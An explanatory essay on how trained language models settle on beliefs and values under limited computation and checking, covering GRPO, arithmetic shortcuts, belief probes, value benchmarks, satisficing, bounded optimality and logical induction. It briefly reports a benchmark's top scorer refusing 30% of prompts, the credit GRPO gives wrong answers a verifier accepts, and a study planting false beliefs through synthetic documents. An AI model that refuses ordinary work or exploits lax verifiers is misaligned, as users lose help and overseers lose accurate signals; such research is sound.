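# How trained AI models settle on beliefs and values when computation and checking are limited

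## What it means for a trained model to settle on a belief or a value

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure starts the parameters at random and changes them gradually until the function's outputs resemble examples supplied by its developers, or score well under a grading method they supply. During training, the model comes to treat some claims as true and to favour some outcomes over others. The model "settles" on whatever beliefs and values its parameters encode when training stops, because the parameters stay fixed after that. The term does not imply that the model deliberates.

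Neither the model nor the people who train it can check more than a small part of what goes into training. The beliefs and values the model settles on therefore depend heavily on what the training procedure does with the rest, and understanding that requires some knowledge of the procedure.

### How training changes a model

Take a toy model with a single parameter *w*, which predicts *y* as *w* times *x*. The training example is *x* = 2, *y* = 6, and *w* currently stands at 2, so the model predicts 4. The loss is a number that measures the error; here let it be the square of the miss, which makes it 4. The gradient is the slope of the loss as *w* changes. It comes to −8, meaning that a larger *w* would lower the loss. One step of gradient descent moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* becomes 2.4, the prediction 4.8 and the loss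 1.44. Repeat this and *w* closes in on 3. A real network does the same for all its parameters θ at once:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where *L* is the loss and η the learning rate. The step responds to the slope at the current position, on the examples at hand. Nothing in the formula represents *why* an answer is right.

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts a very large body of text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. The loss measures how well the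 model predicted the text, not whether the text is true, so if the passage had put New Orleans in Texas, training would have pushed the model's parameters towards predicting "Texas".

Fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a verifier (a program, a person or another model) scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The stages differ greatly in size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, reports training an existing model to predict 500 billion tokens of text, then fine-tuning it on 776,000 worked examples, then applying reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions.

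The same work introduced a reinforcement learning method that researchers still use in 2026, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model samples a group of answers. The verifier gives each answer *i* a reward $r_i$, and the method computes that answer's "advantage" by comparing it with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In the scheme that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, the verifier gives an answer 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. If two answers in a group of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the passing answers more probable and those of the failing answers less probable. A cap limits any single update, and a penalty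 discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. If only one answer had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's credit depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

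The older standard method trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, to save computation. The formula's result depends only on the rewards, so an accepted error, which is a wrong answer that the verifier passes, gets the same +1.73 as a correct answer.

### Two shortages

Saving a second network is one small response to a shortage of computation, which limits a model both in training and when it answers. In training, it limits the amount of text and the number of parameters a developer can use, and often allows only one full run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, observe that studies of scale usually plot one run per model size, and that repeating large runs takes too much computation. So nobody knows how most large models would have turned out from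 a different random start.

When it answers, a model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, which can cause errors in addition. People add from right to left and carry as they go, but a language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out any carry in advance. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models do this by looking one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, which produces no carry by itself. The carry starts in the units, two places away, and a model that misses it begins its answer with 3, although the sum is 402.

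Verification is also limited, and for more varied reasons. A check may be partial, as when a test runs a program on ten inputs out of millions. It may cost too much. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, limited their study of model values to 550 prompts because they had to pay for another model to grade the answers. It may not be possible yet. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the claim that climate change will cause a global recession by 2050, which a model can learn now but nobody can check until later. Or the question may be too hard for the checker, as with their example of whether string theory is the right framework for quantum gravity. A check can also become inadequate as training continues. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model (a network that predicts how good an answer is) may no longer suffice to supervise the model it trains, and describes retraining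 it on new answers mixed with 10% of older data.

At the other extreme, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* that they verified an entire model trained to add whole numbers, including its handling of rare edge cases.

Limited computation and limited checking are separate problems, although money eases both. When a model works out a long sum, the answer is very easy to check, and the bottleneck is the model's own calculation. For the 2050 claim, more computation can't provide the missing check, and further training only fits the model more closely to the available text and grades.

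### Several solutions, one training record

Suppose a model trains on every sum of two whole numbers whose total is below 100. There are 5,050 such sums, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. The trained model gets them all right. What has it learned?

It might have a lookup table with 5,050 entries, the carrying procedure that children learn at school, or a truncated rule that adds the last two digits of each number and ignores anything further left.

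| Solution | 47 + 38 (in training) | 67 + 58 | 167 + 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 85 | no entry | no entry |
| Carrying procedure | 85 | 125 | 225 |
| Truncated rule | 85 | 125 | 125 |

The table, the carrying procedure and the truncated rule all have zero training error, so the loss is the same for each. This is called underdetermination, which means that several solutions fit the training data, or pass the checks, equally well. Testing on held-out sums from the same range would reveal any gaps in the table, but it would never distinguish the carrying procedure from the truncated rule.

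In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found the truncated rule in practice. They trained a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) on 100,000 sums in which the longer number had four digits. It scored 100% on sums of up to four digits and 0% on sums of five to nine digits. They then compared the same model's answers with the results of adding only the last four digits of each number, and it scored 100% at every length. Given 91,234 + 15,678, such a model answers 6,912 instead of 106,912, even though it makes no errors on sums like those in its training data.

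Xu and colleagues argue that the network could have represented true addition, and they attribute the outcome to its use of absolute positions to encode where each digit sits. They point to earlier experiments with relative positions, in which models trained on five-digit numbers could add twenty-digit ones. The training sums alone therefore do not determine which candidate the network learns. There are also other candidates. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized language models and concluded that they represent numbers along a kind of helix and add by manipulating it, which is not a method taught in school.

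Even when the data, design and settings are fixed, the random starting point can determine what a model learns. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of different random starts on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one for models that had learned a rule that works on longer sums and one for models that mostly had not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that certain abilities arrive abruptly and at random during training in small language models of 14 to 410 million parameters, based on ten random starts at each size. The share of successful runs grows with model size, so chance probably matters less for a given skill in a larger model. Gradient descent also has biases, including one towards simpler functions.

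A few well-chosen checks can greatly change what a model learns. In *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), small models trained on three-digit sums had all the parts of the carrying procedure about 500 passes into training, then began to lose them as they specialised in three digits. The candidate solutions disagree on six-digit sums, and adding 100 of these to the training set produced models with nearly perfect six-digit addition. In arithmetic, anyone can find the cases where candidate solutions disagree and supply the right answers, but nobody can do this for much of what a language model reads.

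### When a model has a belief

A belief, for a model, is an internal state that makes it treat a claim as true across different questions and uses. The truncated rule is a mistake about sums, and calling it a belief would be a stretch. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would justify ascribing a belief to a model. An experimenter can infer people's beliefs by offering them money for accurate forecasts and seeing how they bet, but a language model can't collect the money. However, researchers can inspect and alter everything inside the model. They can train a probe, a separate small model that reads the language model's internal activity as it processes a sentence and decodes whether the language model marks that sentence as true.

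Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for such a marking, all matters of degree. The first is accuracy, meaning that on topics where the model should know the answer, the marking should mostly agree with the facts. Accuracy alone isn't enough. An earlier team had built probes that did well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France", but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probes had picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. The researcher therefore faces underdetermination too, because a probe can only learn from settled claims, and among those "true" largely coincides with "easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists".

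Coherence requires the marking to respect logic and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, a model shouldn't mark as true both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd. But coherence isn't enough to establish that the marking tracks truth, since a marking of what most Westerners believe would be roughly coherent too. Uniformity requires the same marking to work across subjects such as cities, numbers and job applicants. The two philosophers concede that there is some weak evidence against it, because the internal direction that separates true from false can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. Use requires the model's output to depend on the marking, which researchers can test by changing the internal state. If pushing the state for "umbrellas help keep people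 dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the model was relying on that state.

Some critics reject attributing beliefs to language models because, they say, a language model only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains some of the time because doing so helps them reproduce.

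A subtler objection is that talk of model beliefs is only a convenient way for people to summarise a complicated machine. Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree. Their criteria deliberately include usefulness to the interpreter; they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and they prefer accuracy to reasonableness partly because it is easier to test. They also allow that language models may contain nothing that meets the criteria, in which case speaking of beliefs would help much less. But whether it helps depends on facts about the model, such as whether an edit to an internal state changes its advice about umbrellas, and those facts are the same whatever anyone calls that state. They are enough for asking what training produces, and they leave open whether the model has any experience of believing.

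What a model says when asked can differ from what it has settled on, as Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Believe It or Not*. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. One method put the claim into the model's instructions in the most persuasive form they could find. Another fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the claim holds, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both kinds of model repeated the claim and used it in related tasks. For example, models taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F applied that figure elsewhere. But when another model argued against the claim over four turns, the instructed models often gave it up, while the fine-tuned ones mostly held on and sometimes argued back. The claims also looked much more like genuine knowledge inside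 the fine-tuned models.

By these tests, the fine-tuned models had something close to a belief, while the instructed models had mostly a report. Some cases fall in between. A model fine-tuned to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it. The question of whether that model "really" believes in the inverse cube law probably has no good answer, but one can list the uses in which it treats the law as true and those in which it treats it as false.

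### Values and stated opinions

A value similarly differs from an opinion that a model states once, because a value is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes or positions over others across situations. Bhatia and colleagues call the position in a single answer a stance. They measure a model's value on a topic such as immigration as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral. They average over 50 questions with five sampled answers each, so a single answer has little effect on the result.

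An average can mislead, because a model that agrees with whoever is asking may score the same as one whose answers vary at random. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) therefore put each issue to a model twice, from opposite sides. For example, they ask it to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers and, in a separate prompt, why it believes that they are a necessary part of development. The benchmark has about 115,000 such pairs, drawn from Wikipedia's coverage of controversies. A model scores 100 if its two answers always agree and 0 if they always conflict. The models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored from about 7 to 69, with GPT-4o at 25.

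Those scores are easy to misread. The scoring counts two refusals as perfect agreement, and the top scorer, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused 30% of the prompts (although Claude Sonnet 4 came within half a point of it while refusing under 7%). The judge, itself a language model, gave only 82 to pairs of answers written to agree completely, so 69 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. The prompts also more or less order the model to argue a side, so a low score can't distinguish a model with no views from one that has firm views but argues either side on request, as a barrister might. Distinguishing them would require seeing what the model favours when nobody has assigned it a side, and researchers dispute how stable those preferences are.

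## Satisficing and bounded rationality as theories of limited choice

Much of the work in economics and psychology on choice under limited computation goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In two papers of the mid-1950s, he argued that people and animals usually take the first option that meets a standard they have set, rather than searching for the best one. He called this satisficing. Later theorists tried to define the best that can be done within such limits, such as the best program for a given machine or the best use of limited thinking time. If a trained model does as well as its limits allow, we can largely predict what it settles on from its limits and its goal, but if it satisfices, the result also depends on which options it happens to try first.

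### What Simon's chooser lacks

The "economic man" of traditional theory knows every option and what each would lead to, or at least the probability of each outcome. He can rank all the outcomes on a single scale, and he calculates which option comes out highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence of anyone performing such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed treating limits on computation as part of the problem, just like physical limits such as how fast an animal can run.

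Simon's main simplification replaces the scale of payoffs with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Pass-or-fail rewards in reinforcement learning are payoffs of the same kind. Someone selling a house might count any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory, which makes $15,000 the aspiration level. One objection is that this gives offers of $16,000 and $25,000 the same value, although $25,000 is better. Simon replied that a seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, in which case the seller never chooses between the two.

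The two-valued payoff greatly reduces the amount of search. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, where eight further moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> sequences of play. He looked only for lines that led to a clearly won position and dropped a line once the opponent had a good answer to it, so he had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

Satisficing also lets a chooser handle goals that share no common measure. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone booking a hotel room who wants it to cost under $150, lie within five miles of a conference, have three stars and include breakfast. She checks rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions, without deciding how many dollars a mile is worth. But this method treats $149 and $1 alike, ignores anything outside the list, and does not let a strength on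 one condition make up for a shortfall on another. She may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a long search eventually ends with an acceptable option. A chooser can also respond to failure by looking for more options instead of lowering the standard, and Simon called choosers who tend to do this more persistent. He had given students and friends a problem about a hot-dog stand in which the payoff depended on an event whose probability nobody could compute. They disliked the options on offer and tried to invent safer ones. This is only a casual observation, as Simon presented it.

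Simon also admitted that he had no theory of the order in which chess players examine moves. A player who finds one forced mate plays it without checking for others, so he couldn't predict which mate the player would choose. This is another case of underdetermination, because the standard rules out some options and the choice among the rest depends on the order of search.

The second paper, from 1956, dealt with the environment. In his autobiography, quoted in Collins's *Simon's Models of My Life*, Simon recalled that the paper showed how simple choice mechanisms could keep an organism alive in an uncertain world, even with several needs that it could not weigh against each other. How well a crude rule works depends on the environment. Suppose food lies at one spot in 10,000, and an animal sees 1,000 new spots with each step and can go 100 steps without eating. If it wanders at random and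 walks to any food it sees, it starves about once in 22,000 searches. With food at one spot in a million, the same rule leaves it starving about nine times in ten.

### A search with a known cost

A small search problem shows how close satisficing can come to optimising, and where the two part. Offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each draw costs *c*. The searcher needs a level *r* at which to stop. One more draw beats *r* with probability 1 − *r*, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − *r*)/2 on average. The expected gain from drawing again is the product of the two, and the best level is the one at which that gain just equals the cost:

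$$\frac{(1-r)^2}{2} = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

At *c* = 0.02 the best level is 0.8. One offer in five meets that level, so the search takes five draws on average and costs 0.10. The accepted offer averages 0.9, so the net value is 0.8. At *c* = 0.08 the best level drops to 0.6, the search takes 2.5 draws on average, and the net value is 0.6. The net value equals the best level in both cases because a searcher holding an offer of exactly *r* at that level gains nothing on average by continuing. Simon derived the same property for his house seller in an appendix, where the best asking price on any day equals what the seller can expect from waiting.

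Someone following this rule resembles a satisficer in taking the first option that meets a standard, but calculating that standard requires knowing the cost of drawing another offer and the whole distribution of offers. Simon remarked that the seller needs far more information to work out the best price than to act on it. He suggested that a seller without that information would start high, watch the offers, and adjust the price until an offer was acceptable, without calculating any probabilities.

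We can estimate that seller's loss by considering a searcher who knows nothing about *c*, starts the level at 0.9, and lowers it by 0.1 after each refusal.

| Stopping rule | Average draws | Net value, *c* = 0.02 | Net value, *c* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Starts at 0.9, falls by 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

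The falling level achieves 93% of the best possible value when the penalty per draw is small and 87% when it is large. But it relies on a sensible starting point. If the offers ran only from 0 to 0.5, the searcher would waste the first five draws.

The word "satisficing" therefore covers both a level that someone has computed as optimal and a level that comes from habit and trial. An observer who sees people stop at 0.8 can't tell which it is until circumstances change. If the cost of a draw rises from 0.02 to 0.08, someone who calculates drops to 0.6 before the next offer, while someone following a habit stays at 0.8 and nets 0.50 until something changes the level. Simon later used the word for both. Athenarium's *Rationality, search, and satisfaction* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that people can satisfice by finding the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution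 for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. The formula above is an optimum for a simplified world, since real offers don't come with a known distribution.

### The best program for a machine

Simon's successors in computer science kept the limits and put the optimum back. In the 1990s Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a theory of bounded optimality, which applies to whole programs instead of single choices. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, give the definition:

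$$P_{\text{opt}} = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(f(P, M), E, U)$$

Here *M* is a machine, $\mathcal{P}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and *f*(*P*, *M*) is the behaviour that results from running *P* on *M*. *V* is that behaviour's expected score in environment *E* under performance measure *U*. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action in every situation, whether or not any machine could work it out. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best overall among those its machine can run.

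The two can disagree in every case. Suppose each draw costs 0.02 in half of the searches and 0.08 in the other half, and the searcher's machine can't detect the cost, so it can use only one fixed level. The average cost is 0.05, and the best fixed level is 0.68. That level is too low for the low-cost searches and too high for the high-cost ones, but no program this machine can run does better. It nets 0.68 on average, compared with 0.70 for a searcher that can detect the cost.

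The definition doesn't require the agent to find the program itself. A designer, natural selection or a training run might search for it, and any of them could fail. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that ordinary machine learning seldom makes resource limits an explicit part of the problem, and that learning algorithms mostly follow a fixed course with few decisions along the way. So we shouldn't assume that a trained network is the best program its hardware could run. The definition also doesn't settle whether gradient descent even satisfices, because that depends on the training procedure.

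Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have championed, applies a similar idea to people. The theorist states the problem a person is solving, lists the available mental operations and the time and effort each takes, and works out which procedure best balances good decisions against that time and effort. The theorist then compares that procedure with what people do and revises the assumptions where the two differ. Someone who stops searching at 0.6 may look careless if each draw seems to take time and attention worth only 0.02. If each draw really takes time and attention worth 0.08 to that person, 0.6 is exactly the right place to stop. Thorstad adds that some simple rules reliably outperform complicated ones, even before counting the time and effort they save.

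### Paying for information

A related family of models puts the cost on information. The chooser starts with default probabilities $p_0(a)$ for each action *a* and pays for moving away from them. If the price is 1/*b* for each unit of divergence from the default (measured in the way standard in information theory), the best achievable choice probabilities are:

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\, e^{\,b\,U(a)}$$

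*U*(*a*) is the value of action *a*. When *b* = 0, the chooser follows the default regardless of the actions' values, and as *b* grows, it becomes almost certain to pick the best action.

Suppose a chooser faces two options, worth 1 and 0, that are equally likely to be chosen by default. With *b* = 1, the chooser picks the better option 73% of the time, since *e*/(*e* + 1) is 0.73. With *b* = 3, this rises to 95%. After subtracting the penalty for information, the chooser's net value is higher with the remaining mistakes than it would be without them.

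| Policy | Net value, *b* = 1 | Net value, *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Follow the formula | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Always pick the better option | 0.31 | 0.77 |

When information is expensive, insisting on the better option every time is worse than tossing a coin.

The result depends on the default probabilities $p_0$ as well as on *b*. If the better option starts with a probability of only 0.1, the formula gives it 23% at *b* = 1 and 69% at *b* = 3. When reinforcement learning penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model in the form described here, the ideal end point of training follows the same formula, with the reference copy's probabilities as $p_0$ and the reward as *U*. An answer that the reference copy almost never gives can then stay rare even though it earns full reward.

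The exponential form can also be derived from satisficing. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) needed a model of imperfect choice so that robots could infer what people want from behaviour such as pushing the robot away or switching it off. They describe a satisficer as someone whose average reward falls short of the best by a fixed amount ε. Many sets of choice probabilities have that average, so they take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out, to avoid building in further assumptions. Maximising entropy under a constraint on the average always gives probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where *r* is the reward and β depends on ε. For the options worth 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1, a shortfall of 0.05 gives β = 3, and a shortfall of 0.5 gives β = 0, which is random choice. Their definition of entropy allows for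 a non-uniform starting measure, which corresponds to $p_0$.

Jeon and colleagues go too far in concluding that satisficing and this kind of choice are equivalent. Their threshold applies to the average reward, whereas Simon's applies to each option. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the aspiration level is 0.8. A satisficer who meets them in random order takes the options worth 1 and 0.9 half the time each and never takes the third, for an average of 0.95. The exponential rule with the same average takes the three options about 59%, 40% and 1% of the time. Unlike Simon's chooser, it favours the better of the two satisfactory options and occasionally takes the worthless one. The derivation shows how to predict a chooser's behaviour when only their average reward is known.

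### Choosing how good a target to learn

In the theories discussed so far, the chooser has a fixed problem and limited means of solving it. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys work in which a learner also chooses what to learn. It contrasts this work with resource-rational analysis, which looks for an optimal policy within the constraints. The learner in the surveyed work instead aims for a policy it knows is suboptimal, because that policy takes less information to find.

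The mathematics comes from compression theory. The rate-distortion function *R*(*D*) gives the smallest number of bits needed to reconstruct something with an average error of at most *D*. For example, a perfect copy of a record of 1,000 coin tosses needs 1,000 bits. If 11% of the tosses may be wrong, about 500 bits are enough, provided the information to keep is chosen well. Storing half the tosses and guessing the rest also takes 500 bits, but gets about 25% wrong.

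In the learner's case, the thing to compress is the environment itself. To control a physical system perfectly, it might have to learn the laws of motion almost exactly, which could take more bits than it will ever collect. So it looks for a simplified environment in which actions have nearly the same value as in the real one, and sets out to learn that. It acts on a guess drawn from its current beliefs about the simplified environment, observes what happens, and updates. Arumugam and colleagues report an upper limit on what such a learner can expect to lose, compared with the best policy, over *K* attempts of *H* steps each:

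$$\text{loss} \le \sqrt{\Gamma K R(D)} + 2K(H+1)\sqrt{D}$$

Γ is a finite constant, and *D* is the tolerated squared error in the values of actions. The first term is the loss from learning, which shrinks as the target gets coarser. The second is the loss from using a coarse target. With nine steps per attempt, each worth at most 1, an error of 0.01 in the values adds at most 0.2 to the loss on every attempt. The first term grows with the square root of *K* and the second with *K*, so a learner needs a more precise target when it has more attempts ahead of it. The method also lets the learner recompute the target before each attempt, as its knowledge improves.

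This theory comes closer than the others to a rational account of settling for less, but it reduces the information the learner needs from the environment, not the computation. Finding the best simplified environment means comparing a huge number of candidates, which could easily take more computation than the learner saves. Arumugam and colleagues leave it to future work to turn these results into plausible models of human decisions.

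### Deciding how long to deliberate

Every theory that takes the effort of thinking into account faces a regress, because working out how much to think takes more thinking. Thorstad gives the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement. Deliberating takes effort, so the person should also consider which way of deliberating to use, but comparing those ways takes effort too, and so on. Each new level improves the description of the problem for the same reason as the one before. But the full description soon looks nothing like a problem that a limited person could face, because the effort of solving each level rises quickly while the benefit shrinks.

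Some theorists accept an infinite regress of deliberation and try to prove that it converges, so that after enough levels (possibly infinitely many) further deliberation changes nothing. Thorstad doubts that people with limited cognitive resources respond to infinite regresses at all. He also cites a result by the economist Philippe Mongin, in which a solution exists only if the deliberation leads to the same action whatever the state of the world, and so ignores all evidence.

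The philosopher Jon Elster's answer was to stop at some level and satisfice. Thorstad replies that someone must still choose the aspiration level, the rule for adjusting it and the order of search. In the search example, someone had to choose the starting level of 0.9 and the step of 0.1, and choosing them well is another decision problem.

His own proposal is to judge each level separately. Booking a hotel room is rational if no other room has higher expected value, and deliberating by satisficing is rational if no other way of deliberating has higher expected value, counting the effort. The verdicts can differ because the effort of deliberating affects the value of a way of deliberating but not the value of a room. So the conference-goer may have deliberated well and booked the wrong room. A person then doesn't need to solve all the levels at once, and faces only those at which they can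 do something, probably the first few.

Simon, by contrast, called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so any answer that a good method produces counts as rational. Thorstad's counterexample is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Experiments suggest that they have some sense of the risk of error, and few of them go wrong when the numbers make the wrong answer less tempting, so their habit of trusting quick answers may be sound. The answer is still wrong, and people take it back when someone explains the mistake, but a theory that judges the answer by the habit behind it gives no grounds for criticizing the answer.

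Thorstad also keeps a maximising standard at every level. The philosopher Michael Slote instead holds that a good enough act is right even when a better one is available. In Slote's example, a woman sells her home for a satisfactory price although she could have had more with no added delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational. This objection doesn't apply to Simon's seller, who doesn't know whether a better offer is coming and might lose out by waiting.

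Separating the levels answers the worry that nothing a limited agent does could count as rational. It is less useful to an agent that wants to know when to stop thinking. Thorstad suggests that people decide this largely by the feelings of confidence or doubt that arise as they deliberate, which seems plausible. The separation also helps in assessing trained networks. Training on four-digit sums may have been a sensible use of computation, even though the truncated rule it produced is wrong about longer sums.

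### What an assumed cost can explain

Theorists who are free to choose the cost can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the search example, for any stopping level *r*, a cost of (1 − *r*)²/2 per draw makes that level the best one. A theorist can therefore explain someone who stops at 0.7 by assuming a cost of 0.045 per draw, and someone who takes the first offer above 0.3 by assuming a cost of 0.245. The information-cost formula is equally flexible. When two options are equally likely by default, some value of *b* fits any success rate from 50% up to just under 100%, and adjusting the default as well makes it possible to fit any rate at all.

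The usual reply is to estimate the cost in one situation and test it in another. If a searcher stops at 0.7, the theory implies a cost of 0.045 per draw. Doubling that cost should lower the stopping level to 0.58 and the average search from 3.3 draws to 2.4. If the searcher's behavior doesn't change, the explanation, or at least the estimated cost, was wrong. Similarly, someone who picks the better of two options 73% of the time when they differ by 1 should pick it 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Measuring the cost independently, for example by timing people, further limits the freedom to fit the theory to the behavior.

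The aspiration level in satisficing must also be constrained, because a theory that lets it move freely can explain any choice. But satisficing has implications that are hard to get from an exponential rule. A satisficer with a limit of $150 should be indifferent between rooms at $149 and $100 if both meet the other conditions, and should take whichever comes up first, so reversing the order of the list should reverse the choice.

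Researchers can count the computation a neural network does rather than guess it. A network of a given size does about the same amount of arithmetic per token whether its parameters encode the carrying procedure or the truncated rule, and the ordinary loss doesn't penalize computation. Saving computation when the network runs therefore can't be why training produced one rule and not the other.

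## What a limited reasoner should believe about things it cannot compute

The theories of limited choice mostly take the chooser's probabilities as given. For example, the searcher who calculated a stopping level already knew how likely each offer was and could do the algebra. But a reasoner with limited computation may also be unsure about things that follow from what it knows, and standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty.

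### Uncertainty that thinking could remove

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs but not what it will output. The program's input may depend on a coin toss the person didn't see, in which case no amount of thinking will help. Or the program may compute the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi, in which case the person has all the information they need but hasn't worked out the digit.

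Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. So a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, a similar argument puts the probability of a 7 at 0. Someone who hasn't computed the digit should presumably say about 10%, but the rule excludes any probability between 0 and 1. Only a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs can obey it.

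The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule only after the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this leaves open what to believe before the proof.

The classic defence of the probability rules is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is certain to lose money (a "Dutch book"). This defence has the same fault, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit can also take money from someone who sensibly gives it a 10% chance of being 7. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by limiting the bookmaker's computation too.

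### A market in mathematical claims

Their theory, logical induction, divides time into days. A slow deductive process outputs theorems as the days pass. By day *n*, for example, it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner gives each sentence of a formal language a price between $0 and $1, which serves as its probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise.

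In one example, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about primes, at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one of Goldbach's conjecture, paying a net $2.47. Selling a share means owing $1 if the sentence is true. Once the deductive process has published 1 + 1 = 2, the trader is ahead by 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and by $1.53 if it is false. Before that, a cautious accountant must also allow for 1 + 1 = 2 being false, and the trader could then lose up to $6.47.

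A trader here is a program that produces its orders for day *n* within a number of steps limited by a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³, so it can run for longer each day, but not exponentially longer. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, for a sentence such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents", a trader could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 or above, leaving no price at which trade stops. When orders vary continuously, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones does neither at some price in between.

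Write $T_i$ for the trader's transactions on day *i*, $D_n$ for the theorems published by day *n*, and $\mathbb{W}$ for an assignment of true and false to all sentences. The trader exploits the market if the set of possible valuations

$$\left\{ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) : n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. "Consistent" here means only that the assignment respects the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not", since a limited reasoner couldn't check for deeper contradictions.

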